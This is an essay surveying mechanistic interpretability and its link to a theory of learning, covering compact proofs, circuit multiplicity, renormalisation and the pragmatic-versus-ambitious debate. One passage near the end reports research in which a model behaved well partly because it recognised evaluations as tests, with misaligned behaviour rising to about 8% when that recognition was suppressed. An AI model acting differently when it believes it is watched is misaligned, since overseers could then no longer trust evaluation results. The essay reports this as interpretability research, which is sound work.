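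In a simple sum, a hundred errors of 0.01 with random signs typically add up to about 0.1, but in the worst case they add up to 1. A proof can use this cancellation only if someone can explain why it happens. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation, and suggest estimating the typical case instead of proving a bound on the worst one. This is a serious problem for larger models, where errors can combine in many more places.

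Better explanations lead to better proofs. Among proofs of the same type, the bound was tighter for networks whose attention table was closer to a single pattern. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade the accuracy and simplicity of mechanistic explanations, regardless of how researchers found them. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used compact proofs to compare rival accounts of networks that learn to combine mathematical operations, such as rearrangements of four or five objects. The paper's own account gave shorter proofs of tighter bounds than earlier accounts did.

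Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, extended the method to MLPs. They studied transformers that add modulo 59 with the pizza algorithm, in which the MLP has to double an angle. Earlier researchers had confirmed the doubling by trying every input. Yip and colleagues found that the neurons for each frequency have phases spread around the circle, and that each neuron's output phase is twice its input phase. Adding up the neurons is then like estimating the area under a curve with thin rectangles, and the area has an exact formula:

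∫ ReLU(cos(θ/2 + φ)) · cos(z + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(θ − z)

The integral runs over a full circle of phases φ. The angle of a + b is θ, and the angle of the candidate answer is z.

Here the coarse-graining has an error bound. The curve's slope never exceeds 2, so if n neurons are evenly spaced, the rectangles miss the true area by at most 2π²/n. For 100 neurons this is 0.20, compared with a maximum area of 0.67. The phases in trained networks are less evenly spaced, but the proved error bound was still smaller than the quantity itself. Checking the bound took computation proportional to the number of weights and didn't require running every input.

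All these proofs apply to networks that have finished training. Gross and colleagues contrast their results with those of Nichani and colleagues, who proved that gradient descent creates induction heads in a greatly simplified transformer. One could calculate a separate bound at each checkpoint and plot the proved accuracy over time, but the curve would not predict the proved accuracy at the next checkpoint.

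### Guarantees for language models

Error bounds are harder to obtain for language models, partly because researchers often interpret a substitute for the model, such as a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder (which imitates an MLP using only a few active features). In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) calculated how far such substitutes can differ from the original when the activations vary within a region meant to cover synonyms of the input words.

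In GPT-2, the certified bound on the difference grew in later layers. The largest differences the researchers could find grew too, so loose proofs can't be the whole explanation. Retraining the autoencoder for one layer with verification in mind reduced the bound by about 90%. Even so, only two or three of the 20 most active features were certain to stay among the top 20. The model itself may be part of the cause, since replacing one word with a synonym changed its next-token prediction 21% of the time.

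These bounds apply to one layer at a time because current verifiers can't follow a set of inputs through the whole model. The bounds therefore don't yet account for how errors combine across layers, which ruined the proofs for the much smaller networks.

Other guarantees concern the circuit itself. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents algorithms that find circuits in image models and prove that each circuit agrees with the full network throughout a region of inputs. *Certified Circuits* (2026) guarantees that a limited number of edits to the dataset used to find a circuit won't change which circuit is found. Both guarantees hold within stated limits, but neither covers how a circuit changes during training.

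### Discarding detail scale by scale

Physicists use renormalisation to find out which details of a system matter at larger scales. For example, a long row of small magnets, each pointing up or down, might have a correlation of 0.9 between neighbours. Averaging over the possible states of every second magnet leaves a row of the same kind, with a correlation of 0.9² = 0.81 between the new neighbours. Repeating the step gives 0.66, then 0.43. Each correlation can be calculated from the previous one, without tracking individual magnets.

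More complicated systems have several numbers to follow. Physicists call the ones that grow from step to step relevant and the ones that shrink irrelevant, and they can usually ignore the irrelevant ones at large scales.

In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) propose developing similar methods for neural networks. A researcher would start with a set of features, a way to order them from fine to coarse, and a property of the whole network to preserve within a chosen margin of error. The method would produce a smaller set of features, rank them by relevance, and put an upper bound on how much the discarded ones could matter. Ideally, it would guarantee that no change confined to the discarded features could alter the property by more than a known amount.

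This would supply the map, the link and the error bounds together. But nobody knows the right notion of scale for a neural network, whereas magnets have positions that show which ones are neighbours. For language models, Greenspan and colleagues suggest several candidates, including the length of the context and the strength of correlated patterns in the activations. They also see a resemblance to renormalisation in sparse autoencoders, where one feature for scientists may split into separate features for Einstein and Turing as the autoencoder gets larger. However, they don't regard the autoencoder's size as the scale itself. They warn that some details, which physicists call dangerously irrelevant, shrink at every step yet still affect the large-scale result.

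So far this is a research agenda. Its two main goals are to develop a toy model of renormalisation in networks and a general tool for trained models, and neither has been achieved yet. The researchers acknowledge that guarantees from idealised settings may weaken in real ones, and that networks may not have the properties that make renormalisation so powerful in physics.

Unlike causal abstraction and compact proofs, the agenda explicitly includes training as well as finished networks. However, each step of renormalisation moves from a finer description to a coarser one, not forward in time. The rule for the magnets predicts how the row looks at lower resolution, but not how the magnets will move. Even a successful scheme would therefore need a separate law for how the coarse features change during training.

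### General rules from many circuits

All of these methods need a way to recognise the same circuit in different networks. Biderman and colleagues note that researchers who find a circuit in GPT-2 Small typically don't know whether it also exists in GPT-2 Medium, in another training run or at earlier checkpoints. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* similarly asks how local findings can accumulate into knowledge of mechanisms.

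Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026), in *From Circuit Evidence to Mechanistic Theory*, approach this question with inductive logic programming, in which a computer searches for general logical rules that fit a set of examples. One description of each circuit records what its components do, based on their causal effects and the roles of the tokens they handle. The other is a set of rules about how the components are arranged, in terms that don't depend on the model's size.

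Rules in this form are easy to compare. A rule such as "an earlier head feeds a later head" is more general than "an earlier head feeds a later head that copies a token", because every circuit that fits the second also fits the first. This makes precise the claim that two circuits are of the same type, or that one is a special case of the other.

Aljaafari and colleagues found that the learned rules distinguished circuits with different structures much better than standard ways of comparing graphs or lists of features, and that the rules transferred across model sizes and architectures. The component descriptions also separated tasks that the models solve by copying with attention from tasks in which MLPs bind pieces of information together.

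This helps define the microscopic variables. But a rule about what circuits have in common doesn't predict when one will form or how much it will lower the loss. The approach describes existing circuits, although researchers could test successive checkpoints to see when a circuit first fits the rules.

### Could the approaches be combined?

| Approach | What it supplies | Error bounds | What it covers |
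|---|---|---|---|
| Low-dimensional training laws (Musat and colleagues) | Variables, map, law and link, for artificial tasks | Order of magnitude | Training |
| Causal abstraction | Map from a network to an algorithm | Measured averages | Finished network |
| Compact proofs | Link from an explanation to accuracy | Proved, but often loose | Finished network |
| Renormalisation | Plan for a map, a link and bounds | A goal | Training and finished network |
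| Inductive logic | Rules for recognising a type of circuit | Not its aim | Finished networks |

One can imagine these parts fitting together for induction heads. Logical rules would identify the heads, an alignment would map their activity to the steps of an algorithm, a training law would predict when they form, and a proof would use the explanation to bound accuracy.

A map that works for a finished network may leave out what the training law needs. In the two-weight network, the value between the two multiplications is ax. If a researcher copies this value from a run on another input x′, the output becomes abx′, which is sx′ whatever the imbalance c is. Setting the value to zero makes the output zero, again whatever c is. Matching interventions and ablations would therefore both support a description that contains only s. That description would capture the network's computation perfectly,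 but it could not predict whether s takes 0.60 or 3.45 units of time to reach one half.

Measurements of the weights can recover the missing information. In this network, the Fisher trace, which measures the output's total sensitivity to small changes in the weights, equals a² + b², the factor missing from the law for s. A bridge to a theory of learning may therefore need to describe both what circuits compute and the geometry of the weights that implement them.

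## Could circuits be the wrong level for a theory of learning?

Trying to connect circuits to whole networks is worthwhile only if circuits are a sensible place to start. Some critics think researchers should start with a network's overall behaviour instead. Others accept that circuits exist but doubt that their details matter, that any one explanation of a network is the right one, or that studying a trained network can show why it has those circuits. Several of these objections count more against the prospect of reverse-engineering an entire model than against the prospect of a theory of learning.

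### Studying complex systems from the top down

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that large models are complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact weakly and non-linearly. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracking molecules, and few psychologists explain behaviour by adding up the contributions of neurons. Hendrycks and Hiscott say AI researchers should likewise start with higher-level properties.

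They also argue that an explanation short enough for a person to keep in mind probably can't capture everything a model does. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while such an explanation takes up about a kilobyte. If it captured everything, the model itself could probably be far smaller. The details it leaves out will tend to be the rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

Hendrycks and Hiscott think the track record of mechanistic interpretability supports their view. DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components involved in a single task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-weight model, and those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which finds and adjusts patterns of activity spread over many neurons. They point out that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers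 remove whole layers, which suggests that studying individual parts reveals little.

Circuits could underpin a theory of learning even if nobody tracked them to make everyday predictions, so the weather comparison doesn't rule them out. Forecasters use equations that treat air as a fluid, and physicists can derive those equations from the motion of molecules. The compression argument is about describing a finished model, but the program that trains the model can fit on a few pages even if the resulting weights take up terabytes.

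Representation engineering also looks inside the network. The patterns it studies are directions in the activations, which most circuit researchers would call features, so the dispute is only about neurons and circuits. A network may keep working after losing a layer just because it has backups, like the eight heads in Pythia-1B's bracket circuit.

Hendrycks and Hiscott say it is only an assumption that models work through processes people could grasp. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend that assumption in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, arguing that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, but they too present this as a hypothesis. The hypothesis holds for modular addition but is still open for language models.

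Olah defends starting with small pieces because researchers can study them without assuming a theory. Someone who works from the top down has to decide early which large-scale quantity matters, and may choose badly. The in-context learning score, for example, mostly measured copying, and researchers had to examine individual attention heads to distinguish copying from learning a task.

The top-down objection would be much stronger if a theory that ignored a network's internals predicted both scaling exponents and the timing of new abilities, and adding facts about circuits didn't improve the predictions. That hasn't happened, nor has anyone weakened the objection by using circuits to predict an exception to a scaling law in advance.

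### Does the detail wash out?

The pressure of a gas depends on the speeds of its molecules only through an average:

pressure = (Nm / 3V) × average of v²

where N is the number of molecules, m the mass of each, V the volume and v the speed. The pressure is almost exactly the same whether every molecule moves at 500 metres per second, or half move at 300 and half at 640. If a network's loss is like pressure, many combinations of circuits would produce the same loss curve, and knowing which one a network has would add nothing.

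Simon and colleagues collect evidence for universality, meaning behaviour that very different systems share. Two rival designs for image recognition perform about equally well when researchers match their computing power, data and training methods. Image generators with different architectures produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. They compare this to renormalisation, in which most details "wash out", and treat universality as encouraging for theory. A critic could conclude from the same evidence that circuits are irrelevant, though Simon and colleagues do not.

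The critic could also point to networks that behave identically but work differently inside, like those that add with either the clock or the pizza algorithm. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) reports on 30 small recurrent networks that learned to track, with 100% accuracy, whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. The smallest group of units that carried the answer had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

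However, a detail that doesn't affect one quantity can still affect another. The two-weight networks started with the same loss but took very different times to learn. The nesting and counting rules fitted the same bracket data perfectly but gave opposite answers on the omitted sequences. In physics, iron and nickel lose their magnetism in nearly the same mathematical way, but nickel does so at a much lower temperature because that temperature depends on the metal's atoms. A scaling law could likewise have a universal form but an exponent that depends on details.

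The evidence for universality also has limits. Simon and colleagues note that whether different networks seem to converge on the same representations depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity. Real convergence can even help circuit research, because a circuit found in one model is then worth looking for in others.

A direct test would be to train groups of networks on the same data so that each group forms different circuits, then compare the groups' scaling exponents, learning times and answers to new kinds of input. Explaining any quantity that stayed the same across the groups would not require a theory of circuits. The result will probably differ from one quantity to another, since suppressing copying affected the in-context learning score much more than few-shot accuracy.

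### Many explanations for one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether only one mechanistic explanation of a network can pass the usual tests. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Several algorithms can solve even this simple task. One checks whether at least one input is true and whether both are, and answers "true" if the first check succeeds and the second fails. Another checks whether only the first input is true and whether only the second is, and answers "true" if either check succeeds.

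The network was small enough for an exhaustive search. The researchers first ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and found 85 that gave the right answer every time. They then listed every consistent way to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, and found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit. A single neuron can have more than one reading. Suppose its output is the number of true inputs (0, 1 or 2). The neuron computes "at least one" (OR) if outputs of 1 and 2 both count as true, and "both" (AND) if only 2 does.

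Next they worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that matched its steps under the swapping test used in causal abstraction. They tried two of the 56 possible algorithms. Both passed perfectly, with a combined 159 different placements in the network.

They repeated the searches on networks of different sizes, each trained on a single logic gate:

| Starting point | What they counted | First XOR network | Median with 2 neurons per hidden layer | Median with 5 neurons per hidden layer |
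|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | Readings of perfect circuits | 45,543 | 38 | 910,000 |
| Algorithm | Perfect placements | 159 | 8 | 3,700 |

No network had exactly one reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow the options to one either. In a larger network that classified handwritten zeros and ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

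Similar results exist for language models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same behaviour. Part of the argument is that a hundred connections can form about 10³⁰ different subsets, so some very different subsets must produce nearly the same output. If the model's top answer leads by a clear margin, the small remaining difference doesn't change the prediction. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of language models. Alternative explanations were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

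One reply is that a two-input task is too simple to rule out many explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added tasks, up to four, and then did not change significantly. Language models perform far more tasks, which should reduce the number of possible circuits, but they are also far larger, which should increase it, and nobody knows which effect is stronger.

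Circuits that look different may also do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used an automated search to extract 75 circuits for copying from five Pythia models, varying how common the copied tokens were. The circuits contained different connections, but the connections that most of them shared recovered at least 99% of their performance in all but the smallest model. Circuits found with rare tokens also generally worked on common ones. The search seems to choose almost arbitrarily among equivalent routes. The same tests did detect a difference in small transformers trained to follow two separate rules, though they could miss very small differences. However, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports differing circuits that were not interchangeable.

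*The Endgame for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Somani, 2026) argues that explanations don't need to be unique if each is sufficient to explain and control behaviour on a stated range of inputs. That may be enough for fixing a fault, but it is less satisfactory for a theory of learning, because two explanations that agree about a finished network can imply different accounts of how it learned.

Training history can also help choose between competing explanations of a circuit, since a good explanation should fit earlier checkpoints too. If the explanations that remain after stricter tests, more tasks and earlier checkpoints all share a core, a theory could aim to predict that core. If incompatible algorithms still pass every test in real language models, a theory may have no fact to predict about which circuit formed.

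### Circuits without a history

In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), Saphra compares training to evolution. Biologists can't fully understand an organ without knowing how it evolved, and Saphra argues that the same is true of structures in a neural network. Some may have been useful early in training and later abandoned, like the human tailbone. Others may be side effects that never did anything, or may have been needed for a later structure to develop. Saphra's examples include the image-classifier neurons that turned out to harm performance.

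Ablation doesn't show conclusively what a component does. Saphra told Quanta Magazine in *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025) that switching off a neuron may make a model bad at French even if the neuron only interacts strongly with the parts that handle French. Interventions can also put a network into states it never encountered in training, where it may behave erratically.

Saphra gives an example from a study of text classifiers in which models trained with different random seeds fell into clusters that generalised differently. Saphra and colleagues suspected that training had trapped the models in separate regions of the loss landscape, but one cluster could have contained slower runs that would eventually join the other. They needed the checkpoints to distinguish these possibilities. The checkpoints showed that models near the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached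 to it, while some others moved to the better cluster.

This is an objection to studying circuits only after training. Researchers can answer it by following circuits through training, as Saphra proposes. Tigges and colleagues noted in 2024 that such work on large language models was scarce. Since then, several groups have followed heads and features through public checkpoints, and *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* connects the features it tracks to performance on particular tasks. The main obstacle is access, since companies rarely release checkpoints and repeated training runs of large models are even rarer.

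A model's training history can also be misleading. Saphra suggests that if a structure is responsible for a function, the two should arise together. Induction heads and few-shot learning do arise together in the Pythia models, even though few-shot learning can develop without much copying. Saphra acknowledges that causal claims require interventions, and recommends comparing many training runs to see whether a structure and an ability vary together.

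The most informative experiment is to prevent a circuit from forming during training. If networks often did just as well without circuits that seem essential in trained networks, the circuits found after training would be poor evidence about learning. If they usually lost the ability that the circuit supports, the image neurons would look more like an exception.

### Is learning mechanics a better starting point?

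Simon and colleagues address a version of the top-down objection, which holds that theories of small parts can't capture the behaviour people care about. They answer that networks need a physics, a biology and a psychology. Learning mechanics is furthest from a model's psychology, and interpretability connects the two. On this view, circuits are an intermediate level, more like cells than molecules. They also agree with Saphra that the mechanisms in a trained network may make most sense in light of the process that produced them.

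They also argue that a theory can be useful before it explains a whole model. Their best example concerns the learning rate. Theorists worked out how it should change with a network's width:

learning rate = η₀ × width^c

where c depends on the type of layer and the optimiser. Engineers can then find the best η₀ on a small network and reuse it on a large one. If c is −1 and the best learning rate at a width of 256 is 0.01, the rate at a width of 4,096 should be 0.000625. This saves a lot of trial and error, and doesn't involve circuits at all.

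One forum reviewer in 2026 liked the paper but found its applications weak. The reviewer thinks learning mechanics has mostly led to more learning mechanics and to after-the-fact explanations of known phenomena. The reviewer considers the learning-rate rule the main exception, but thinks engineers could have found it by experiment or from toy models. The reviewer adds that learning mechanics doesn't try to identify the algorithm inside a particular network, so it can't replace interpretability as a way to audit one. A more sympathetic reviewer, who works in the area, thinks that predicting a scaling exponent would matter mainly as a sign that theorists had found the right concepts.

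These criticisms are fair, but they aren't reasons to start from circuits. Circuit research hasn't predicted a realistic scaling exponent either, and it has produced nothing as useful for training networks as the learning-rate rule.

### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

Interpretability researchers disagree about how much understanding to aim for. In early December 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Nanda had previously reverse-engineered a network that does modular addition, but his team had given up on complete reverse-engineering and now judges its work by measurable progress on safety-related tasks.

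Their main example is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour in existing tests, partly because it recognised them as tests. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in its activations related to this recognition. When they subtracted that direction, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They didn't need a circuit or a theory of training, and the simple direction worked at least as well as sparse autoencoders, which had taken the field years to develop.

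The pragmatic camp doesn't expect much from a general theory soon. Nanda's team is sceptical of basic science without clear milestones, though some members value such work more than others. The team would welcome a method based on singular learning theory if it worked on a real task. It is also wary of toy models and very small language models, which provide most of the evidence connecting circuits to learning.

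In their view, a network contains some prominent, readable structure and a long tail of messy heuristics, and researchers can often ignore the tail. Ignoring it may be reasonable for safety work, but it would be a problem for a theory of scaling. If larger models improve mainly by learning rarer and rarer skills, as the quantization model assumes, then much of what they gain is in the tail.

A few days later, Leo Gao replied for the ambitious camp in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which argues that an approach to safety is more likely to survive changes in AI if people know why it works. Gao also thinks the field is progressing. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain how a model chooses between two names. Gao and colleagues have since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and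 neurons.

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes new models trained so that most of their weights are zero. At a fixed size, such models have simpler circuits but are less capable, although larger ones improve this trade-off. The restriction also poses a difficulty for a theory of learning, because it changes the training process, and the resulting circuits may not be the ones that ordinary training produces. Gao thinks it should be possible to extend the method to existing models.

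Gao expects more from theory than Nanda's team does. Singular learning theory might explain why models generalise, and the theory of belief states might explain the geometry of their representations. Gao also hopes that small, fully understood models will reveal patterns that make larger ones easier to understand. A commenter objected that full understanding is impossible, because a model contains more detail than a person can hold, and being certain of even one answer would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else. But a theory of learning doesn't need such certainty if it predicts averages.

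*The pragmatic interpretability trap* criticizes the pragmatic approach, arguing that researchers who pursue both understanding and useful interventions end up prioritizing the interventions because they are easier to score. A commenter on the DeepMind team's post also objected that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for.

Barez and colleagues list developmental interpretability, the study of how models learn, as an orientation separate from the ambitious and pragmatic ones. Its results could matter to both camps. Suppose researchers could use a measurement based on a theory of circuit formation to predict a harmful behaviour during training, earlier than they could with behavioural tests or a simple direction in the activations. The pragmatic camp would have a task on which interpretability is useful, and the ambitious camp would have evidence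 that understanding a mechanism helps to predict what a model will become.
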